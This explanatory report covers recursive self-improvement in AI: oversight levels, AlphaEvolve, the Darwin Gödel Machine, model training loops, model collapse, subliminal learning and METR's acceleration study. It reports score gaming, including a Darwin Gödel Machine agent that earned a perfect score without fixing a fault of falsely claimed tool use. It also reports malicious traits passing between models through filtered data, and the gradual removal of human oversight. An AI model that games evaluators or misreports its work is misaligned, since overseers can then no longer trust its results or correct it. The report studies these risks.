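# The gains expected from AI systems that improve one another, and the case for keeping humans in the loop

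## What it means for AI systems to improve one another without supervision

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better system, which then helps to build a still better one. The process can involve more than a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, describes a research arrangement spread over AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, in which the gains of one round add to the capacity for the next. Often, one system improves a different one. In May 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms, found better ways to multiply matrices, which sped up the training of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%, according to *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (Hindustan Times, from The Economist, June 2026).

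*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, points out that some AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI contributes anything to improving a model, while others use it only when AI does the whole job. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses the stricter sense, in which an AI system designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. He adds that this idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, and that researchers still lack a clear framework for thinking about where it would lead. Because definitions differ, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. It is easier to examine what people do in a single round of improvement.

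### One improvement cycle

In each round of improvement, people or AI systems choose a goal, propose a change, test it, judge the result and put the change into use. The next round starts from the changed system.

Suppose an email company uses a coding agent (an AI model that can write and run programs) to improve its spam filter, which is itself a small AI model. The goal is to catch more junk without blocking more genuine mail. The agent proposes that the filter also look at how old the sender's web address is. The old and new filters then sort the same stored messages, and an evaluator (the program, model or test that scores a proposed improvement) compares the results. If the new filter does better, it goes live for all customers.

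A person is in the loop when a step cannot go ahead without their decision or approval, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene.

| Step | Engineer in the loop | Engineer on the loop | Engineer absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | Writes the goal | Sees the goal the agent has picked and can overrule it | The agent picks a goal and starts |
| Propose a change | Reads and approves the new code before it runs | Can read the code in a log and stop the work | Nobody reads the code |
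| Run the test | Approves the test messages and starts the run | Watches the run and can halt it | The agent chooses the messages and runs the test |
| Judge the result | Looks at the scores and at some wrongly blocked mail, then accepts or rejects | Gets an alert if the scores look odd and can reverse the evaluator's verdict | The evaluator's verdict stands |
| Put the change into use | Signs off before anything goes live | Can restore the old filter afterwards | The new filter goes live and the next round begins |

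If the engineer goes home for the weekend, work that needs an engineer in the loop waits until Monday, whereas an agent with an engineer on the loop may have replaced the filter several times by then. The engineer's power to intervene is useful only to the extent that they pay attention to what the agent is doing.

An AI system can work without supervision towards a goal that a human has chosen. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team who now works for Anthropic, had spent months cutting the time needed to train Nanochat, a small chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, to just over two hours. In March 2026 he handed the task to an agent called Autoresearch, which cut the time to one hour and 48 minutes in two days and to one hour and 39 minutes five days later. "I didn't touch anything," he told The Economist. He had, however, chosen the goal, and training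 time is unusually easy to score. Karpathy had missed the changes the agent made, though they were ordinary ones, such as better starting values for the training run, and he called none of them particularly novel.

Letting AI systems choose their own goals is a separate step, and people can do it to varying degrees. *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, has three settings for this. In one, the agent receives a named benchmark (a standard test) and feedback on its scores. In another, it receives only a broad area of capability and must define a concrete problem and find its own signs of progress. In the most open setting, people do not specify even the direction of improvement.

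Judging is also hard to hand over, because a score may not capture what people want. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each had 144 hours to turn the same raw language model into a useful assistant without human help. The results were then scored on twenty benchmarks and rated by a panel of human users. Every agent produced a working assistant, and after the organisers corrected for style, people rated the best one level with NVIDIA's own version. But the model with the top score on AIME 2026, a mathematics test, came eighth of ten with the human judges. Selecting by that score alone would have kept a model that people liked less than most of the others. This is only one contest, and a mathematics test isn't meant to measure how pleasant an assistant is to use, but a developer who automates judging has to pick some score.

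The main reason to take people out of the process is speed. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a design for a self-improving system, includes steps that generate thousands of records and repeatedly replay candidate changes, where a person would be "the binding constraint rather than a source of judgement". The design allows for a human at every decision point, a human who controls only the scheduling, or no human at all. In a new field, where there is little evidence of what works, its designers expect a first deployment to use the middle option. They also expect human involvement to shrink as the system's record grows, and call it "a waypoint on the path to autonomy". The plan cannot establish whether a good record in early rounds justifies trust in later ones.

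### Good's argument, and two kinds of recursion

The idea that machines might improve machines predates almost all of the technology involved. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

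In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, he also wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that does not refute his argument, which is about what would follow if such a machine existed. The argument has little bearing on a period in which machines do part of the design work and people do the rest.

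Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the equipment and materials for laying more railways. Ball regards this as the historical norm, and finds it easier to think of technologies that sped up in this way than of ones that did not. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball writes that "as far as we know, strong recursion has never happened". In his view even humans do not qualify, because parents leave their children more knowledge but do not design better brains for them.

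Ball applies the distinction to a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Ball suspects that human researchers very often specify these tasks, working from objectives that human managers have set, which would make the doubling evidence of weak recursion. He also notes that Anthropic's engineering, experiment design and data generation run on computing power, which every leading developer has expanded enormously. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from spending on computing power.

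Ball's suspicion about who specifies the tasks is an inference, as he acknowledges. He thinks even weak recursion could raise capabilities faster over the coming year or so than anything seen so far, with larger risks in fields such as biomedicine and cryptography. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, and equally opposes letting AI control the development of its successors. The harder problem is that a developer can hand over control one step at a time. An engineer might start by writing every goal and end up glancing at a list of goals once a month, and Ball's definitions do not specify where between the two weak recursion becomes strong.

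For AI systems to improve one another entirely without supervision, a long chain of jobs would have to be automated. The Economist lists the people who now build a large model: data scientists who work on theory, coders who put it into practice, systems engineers who scale up small prototypes, staff who find or generate training data, and safety teams who check the result. AI can take over some of these jobs much sooner than others. An AI system may soon write all of a programmer's code, but it may be some time before one can negotiate the purchase of a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

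### Five levels of autonomy

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint from September 2026, grades AI systems from Level 1 to Level 5 by their capacity to improve themselves. It was written by Yi Duan, Ying Liu, Zirui Tang and their colleagues, who include researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when Live Science reported on it in *Could AI ever build itself?* in October.

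CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes five stages of AI self-improvement. At the lowest stage, an AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the next, it chooses how to upgrade itself. Further up, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. At the highest stage, it keeps refining the methods used to improve AI. An improvement counts only if it outlasts the task and passes to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its own answers does not qualify. Duan and colleagues give no timetable, but they expect software engineering to advance through the stages more easily than robotics or scientific discovery.

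A level of autonomy describes who does the work, not whether it succeeds. A system could rewrite its own methods without supervision and make them worse. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reviewed 114 studies of self-improving systems. They argue that a better final product does not show that the improvement process got better, since a fixed process can also produce better products for a while. To show that the process improved, researchers need what they call a swap test, which gives the earlier and later improvement procedures the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what each produces. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better procedure, only 4 made that comparison. Most of the 26 reported some related comparison, usually a favourable one, so the claims may well be true, but the published evidence is mostly insufficient to establish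 them.

### Improving and operating

"Without supervision" can describe how an AI system does its work or how it is improved, and people often confuse the two. A driverless car carries passengers without supervision, but its software may stay the same until engineers train, test and release a new version. Conversely, an automated researcher (an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments toward a given goal) could work unsupervised for a month to improve a program that reads X-rays, while a doctor confirms every reading the program makes.

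Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, put the difference into two equations. Let *x* stand for everything a robot uses to act, *φ* for the procedures that improve it, and *D* for the experience it gathers in round *t*:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*φ*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

*φ*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*φ*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

The top line describes ordinary learning. A robot that drops cups uses its failed attempts (*D*) to update its grip (*x*), under a fixed training procedure. The bottom line applies when the system also detects that its training data contain too few slips, changes how it collects data, and keeps that change for later training. This changes *φ*, and the process is recursive because the new *φ* feeds back into the top line. If *φ* never changes, the robot may get better at grasping but not at learning to grasp. The same component can belong to *x* or *φ*, depending on its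 use. For example, a model that predicts how objects move is part of *x* when the robot uses it to plan a grasp and part of *φ* when it generates practice material.

An experiment in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) keeps improvement unusually separate from operation. An AI coding agent wrote small control programs for a simulated robot, for jobs such as stacking bowls, and revised them over several rounds. People had decided beforehand that a program was fit to operate only if it succeeded in at least 95 of 100 new layouts without a single safety stop. The agent produced passing programs for four of seven tasks. The experimenters then froze the programs and ran three of them on 150 fresh layouts, with no AI model involved and no person steering, and they succeeded 148 times. On harder tasks, the agent reduced the safety stops, in one case from 36 to 4 in 128 trials, but never eliminated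 them, and those programs failed the test.

### How far things stand, and the kinds of evidence

AI now does a large part of the work of building AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude, which also writes most of the company's code, leads 26% of its model research and development, by which it means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. OpenAI announced in the same month an automated "research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in making xAI's models, though he said the process was not yet fully automatic. But no developer has shown a system that built its successor alone. The Economist reported in June that no AI model could do so, although large models could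 build smaller ones on their own and other large ones with human help. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in the summer that people still decided which part of the code the AI should improve, and that Anthropic's developers still had to check its code line by line. Ball, writing after METR's study appeared, saw ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

The gains people hope for from this process are mainly in technology, medicine and transport. Better AI would speed up software development and make computing cheaper. In medicine, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* foresees "enormous good" for science and healthcare, and Ball believes a revolution in biomedicine is achievable in the near term. In transport, AI systems could train and test the software that drives vehicles.

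The evidence for such claims comes in three grades. Independent measurement is the most useful and the rarest, and it is seldom fully independent. For example, METR's study of Anthropic relied on access that Anthropic granted, and critics complained that the company had blacked out much of the data in the public version. Developers' own figures, such as Anthropic's 26%, come from the people who know the work best but who also have a financial interest in selling shares or subscriptions. The third grade is projection, such as the estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor with no human involvement. A January 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think-tank at Georgetown University, describes a scenario in which AI makes research ten, then a hundred, then a thousand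 times as productive as people working alone.

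## How one AI system improves another, and how the process goes wrong

An AI system can improve a separate program, the code of an agent like itself, or a model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A separate program is usually the easiest to check, because an engineer can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare the results. A change to a model's weights is harder to check, since it can alter behaviour that nobody thought to test.

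### Searching over programs

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sped up Gemini's training, improves programs through a process loosely like natural selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first supplies task instructions, an initial program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve puts some of its stored programs into a prompt, and language models, which stay unchanged throughout, write altered versions. AlphaEvolve compiles and runs these, and the evaluator scores them. AlphaEvolve stores only the correct programs with high scores and draws on its store for later prompts.

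Here is a small example with invented numbers. A program decides which machine in a data centre runs each computing job. The evaluator replays 1,000 recorded jobs and reports the percentage that finish on time.

| Program | Parent | Rule for placing a job | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (an engineer wrote it) | Use the machine with the most free memory | 70 | Starting point |
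| B | A | Consider free memory and free processor time | 74 | Kept |
| C | A | Put similar jobs on the same machine | 68 | Kept |
| D | A | Fill one machine before using the next | None (overloads a machine) | Discarded |
| E | B | As B, but memory counts double | 75 | Kept |
| F | C | As C, but avoid busy processors | 81 | Kept |

The language model wrote B, C and D in the first round, and E and F in the second. C scored worse than its parent, so a search that kept only the top scorer would have discarded C and never reached F. AlphaEvolve lowers this risk by selecting for variety as well as scores, for instance by evolving several populations separately. F's score of 81 is probably a little high, since the search picked F for doing well on these particular jobs, and on another week's jobs it might score 77.

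Google uses a program of this kind to allocate work in its data centres. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the program had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip. Before the change went into the design, it had to pass checks that the circuit still worked correctly.

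AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by making a matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster. These figures imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. Since Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, this is a small case of weak recursion. Halving the training time in steps of 1% would take 69 such improvements.

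A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also made Google's Spanner database write 20% less surplus data to storage for each request. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, according to Anant Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google.

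All these figures come from Google, which lists its infrastructure successes without saying how many attempts failed. It does give rates for mathematics. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

People still do much of the work of defining what counts as better for AlphaEvolve. The user typically provides the evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Google DeepMind says that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. Both accounts could be true, because finding out what an evaluator fails to capture may take longer than writing the first version.

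### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve usually revises programs other than itself, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine revises its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests.

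The experiment started with one coding agent, made up of a frozen language model (one whose weights stay fixed), a tool for running commands and an editor that could only view or overwrite whole files. For 80 rounds, the system repeatedly picked a parent from an archive of agents. A second language model read the records of the parent's failed attempts at a task and described one improvement, which the parent wrote into a copy of its own code. The new agent, or child, first attempted 10 coding tasks to show that it could still edit code. If it could, it attempted 50 more, and the most promising children went on to a set of 200. Every child that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

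The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and that the system has not yet explored much. An agent that solves a fraction *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent.

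The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, compared with 20% for its first agent. An agent that people designed by hand solved 51% of the same tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved through changes that a human engineer might also have made. It learned to view selected lines of a file, replace a passage without rewriting everything around it, and make several attempts and have a model choose between them.

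Most of this gain did not need recursion. When the original agent made every modification, the best score was still 39%. Letting improved agents modify themselves added 11 points. The archive mattered more, since a version that could build only on its latest agent reached just 23%. These comparisons somewhat favor the full system, because one run of it cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for either reduced version. Some of the 11 points may therefore have come from the extra spending. The swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend would have given the full and reduced versions the same budget.

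The improvements also carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model used in the run, the improved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19% for the unimproved one. Another agent, which the system evolved on Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, solved 36.8% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 35.6% for the unimproved one. Zhang and colleagues read both results as signs that the improvements generalize, but the second gives little support for that.

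The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its archive or its rule for picking parents, but some of its successors can revise more of the process. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a single editable program containing both the agent that does the task and the agent that generates modifications, so the method of improvement can also improve. It also extends the approach beyond coding. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers two other variations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how productive their whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem.

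Huxiu's *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026), an overview from a Chinese technology site, summarises the newest work. A system called ELITE has several copies of an agent try different changes, then reads their code and merges the compatible changes without scoring each copy on tasks. It raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison but took almost nine times as long. AIDE², an automated researcher, worked on its own code for eight days and found seven successive improvements to its search, memory and handling of context. On four benchmarks that it had not used to select changes, it matched or beat a research agent that engineers had tuned by hand. The AIDE² paper is a preprint, and the underlying language model stayed the same in all these systems.

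### Models that train models

An agent with a frozen model is limited by what that model can do. To get past that limit, developers have to change the model's weights, and AI systems now help at every stage of that work. A "teacher" model writes practice problems and answers, and a grader scores the answers. The grader may be a program that checks each answer or another model that compares it with a written standard. Developers then train a "student" model on the answers that pass, or use the scores as rewards to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model can also practice against copies of itself, a method some developers use for driving software.

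*EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that took 50 steps to train a small Google model to do better on GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The agent read the evaluator's code, collected training material that did not include GPQA's own training data, and trained a first version, which scored zero in a small trial because its answers were in the wrong format. Without help, the agent diagnosed the problem, changed the format of the training examples and trained again. The final version scored 30.1%, with a standard error of about 2 points. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options, so the agent did not teach the model much science.

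In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon worked at a much larger scale. Their system trained a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA for a public logic-puzzle competition. People built and checked a standard training setup beforehand. In each round, eight identical agents each took a fresh copy of this setup. One left its copy unchanged, to measure how much results varied by chance, and the others each tried a different change, such as a new mix of training data. Another agent summarised the results, and a supervising agent rewrote the research plan for the next round, under rules it could not edit.

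Each new round of agents received this plan but always started from the original setup, even when an altered version had done better, because unnoticed side effects would otherwise have piled up. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that handed work to one another like a human research team, but that approach failed because such side effects accumulated. The table shows the scores on the team's internal test and on the competition's public leaderboard.

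| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-built setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The top human entry scored 0.87, and the system placed eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. This is strong evidence that agents can run a costly training campaign without people intervening. It is weaker evidence of recursion, because the trained model did not then train anything. The result also comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated. Shi and colleagues ran the same system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human entries for comparison and claim only that the process ran to completion.

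A few researchers have tried to train models without a separate trainer. Huxiu reports an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights, gained 6.6 points on unseen mathematics problems and kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models either did not improve or got worse.

### Raising the score without doing the job

All these methods keep whatever scores well with the evaluator, so a flaw in the evaluator can become a flaw in the product. In the data-centre example, suppose the evaluator counted every job that stopped before its deadline as finished on time. A program that cancelled slow jobs would score 100. This is score gaming, and any search that keeps high-scoring programs can produce it without any intention to cheat.

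Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed their scores in a side experiment, though not in the main one. Zhang and colleagues had set the system to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have used a tool when they had not. One agent earned the perfect score of 2.0 without fixing the fault, while another scored 1.67 by partly fixing it. Gaming was more common when agents could see the scoring code, so hiding that code is a partial defence.

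In the main run, the model that diagnosed each agent's failures had access to SWE-bench's private tests, so it could have slipped answers into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and the code changes and found no sign of this.

The third round of A-Evolve-Training is a less obvious case. The internal score rose from 0.84 to 0.93, but the competition score rose by only 0.01. The agents had found that the model was weak at equation puzzles and trained it heavily on them. This raised its score on those puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82 but hardly helped in the competition. When the agents later gave equation puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell, but the competition score did not. The plan for the fourth round included an instruction to distrust gains on the internal test.

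Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That is partly fair, since the agents worked out by experiment which puzzles were misleading them. However, the fixed rules already required the supervising agent to trust the competition score over the internal one and to watch the gap between them, so people had anticipated this kind of problem, though not this particular instance. A smaller, similar problem could affect the final result, since the agents checked the competition score after every round and had some chance to adapt to it.

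Researchers have begun to design systems to resist score gaming. Huxiu describes RRSI, which limits how much an agent may change at once and uses a critic model to reject changes that look tailored to a particular test. AIDE² became less prone to gaming as it improved, although nobody had selected for that. On one group of unfamiliar tasks, it gamed the score 32% of the time, down from 55%.

### Loss of variety

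When a model trains on another model's output, it can miss rarer patterns that the first model had learned. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a collection use an unusual construction, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly writes 100 new sentences. The chance that none of them uses the construction is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on these sentences gets no examples of it, and neither does any later model in the chain. As more rare features disappear this way, the output narrows towards the most common patterns.

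Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named this effect model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

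Other researchers objected that developers rarely throw their old data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding new data to the old. In a simple statistical model (linear regression), replacement multiplies the original error by the number of rounds, so that it is ten times as large after ten rounds. If the data accumulate, the error after *n* rounds is the original error multiplied by

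1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which is about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65. Their experiments with language models and image models agreed with the theory.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) also studied regression models in *Strong Model Collapse*, but found that even a very small share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. The two results are compatible, because an error can stay within bounds and still stop falling. Keeping the human data may be enough for a developer who only wants to avoid ruining a model, but it may not be enough for recursive self-improvement, which needs each generation to be better than the last.

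These studies mostly trained models on the previous model's unfiltered output, whereas an improvement loop discards much of that output. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues filtered the generated data with a verifier and found that even an imperfect one could prevent collapse in a mathematical task and in summarising news. But filtering can also reduce variety. A grader biased towards one style of answer will remove other styles from the training data, even when those answers are correct.

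### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can remove only what it recognises, and *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded everything except plain numbers in the expected format and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. In another experiment, they used a teacher that earlier training had made malicious and removed numbers with sinister associations from its sequences. The student still became more likely to give harmful answers to ordinary questions.

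The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that it depends on shared starting weights rather than on a hidden message in the numbers that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher's weights have moved only a short way from that shared starting point, one small training step on any of its outputs will move the student toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The proof covers only that one step, not a full training run, but it is consistent with the experimental results.

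Later work suggests that the effect is easy to disrupt. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those places out of training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually did too. However, a developer who does not know that a teacher has a bad trait cannot easily tell where those places are, or whether rewording has worked.

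Subliminal learning matters for self-improvement because developers often train a new model on the output of an earlier version of the same model, and the effect is strongest in that case. Inspecting the training data does not reliably reveal the effect, so developers also need to test how the new model behaves, including on subjects the data did not cover.

### What checking costs

The remedies for all these failures involve more testing, which already uses more tokens than anything else in some systems. Tokens are the chunks of text that language models read and write, and providers charge for them. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents a series of coding and command-line tasks and let them improve between tasks. For three elaborate methods, verification took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the tokens used for improvement. These percentages exclude the tokens the agents used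 on the tasks themselves, though overviews sometimes quote the figures as shares of the total. With those tokens included, verification took roughly half to three-fifths of all tokens, according to the published totals.

| Method | Tasks solved (average) | Total tokens (millions) | Verification, share of improvement cost | Verification, share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 54.5% | 932 | – | – |
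| Short notes | 59.2% | 951 | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2,553 | 74.8% | 48% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2,727 | 93.6% | 61% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3,036 | 78.1% | 54% |

Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the instructions, tools and control code around a model, and EvoSkill builds up a library of written skills. Verification uses so many tokens because each candidate has to attempt earlier tasks again, often alongside the versions it might replace. In one series, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to recheck programs it already had and 182 million on the actual tasks. The researchers' adaptation of EvoSkill accounts for part of the rechecking, because the original uses a fixed set of test tasks and they had to keep refreshing it.

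The self-improvement method that used the fewest tokens did best. After every four tasks, the agent read excerpts from its recent failures and revised a note of at most 2,048 tokens to use in the next tasks. It never tested whether a new note was better than the old one. On average, this method used 66% to 71% fewer tokens than the elaborate methods, and it solved at least as many tasks in every setting. It still relied on an evaluator, because the agent learned from the benchmark which tasks it had failed. ReasoningBank, another method that used few tokens, had a model judge the agent's work and store lessons from it. It did worse than an agent with no self-improvement method in two of the four settings, tied in one and did slightly better in the other. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the AI judge was at fault.

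The gaps in accuracy are small. On the command-line tasks, three percentage points is about three tasks out of 89, and Zhang, Li and Wang tested only two models and ran those tasks in only one order. They also measured tokens rather than money, and providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed, which makes up much of verification. The elaborate methods might also look better over a longer period, because an improvement that takes a billion tokens to find could be worthwhile if it helps with 10 million tasks, even though it isn't for 89.

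Still, if each new version takes as much checking as the last but brings a smaller gain, progress slows even though every round succeeds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a September survey that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that AI systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It also concludes that existing studies do not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement", and names the quality of feedback and the lack of independent validation among the main constraints.

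## How fast AI development is accelerating, and whether it can sustain itself

AI development at Anthropic has recently sped up, despite the effort that checking takes. The most detailed evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the non-profit METR published on 5 November after working with the company's internal data for 11 weeks.

### What METR found at Anthropic

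Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to data on training and computing power, saw the scores of unreleased models and interviewed staff. One of its measures was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

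The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

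METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but calls that figure uncertain. If that figure and the estimated 1.9-fold speedup are both right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have moved at roughly 1.2 times its old speed.

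Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, but it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. This supports Ball's view that the doubling is weak recursion.

The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He was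 always sceptical of that reading and thinks the internal models rule it out.

A general index can also miss improvements in models' ability to do research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, points out that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 general skills it didn't need for internal work. METR has found public models difficult to assess too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the skills most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

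Whether the true figure is above two matters under Anthropic's safety rules. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when capabilities progress, observed or expected, is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in the filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

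METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to settle this, since it extends well to either side of two. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

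### Objections to the estimate

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning. METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the assessors disagreed among themselves on some points.

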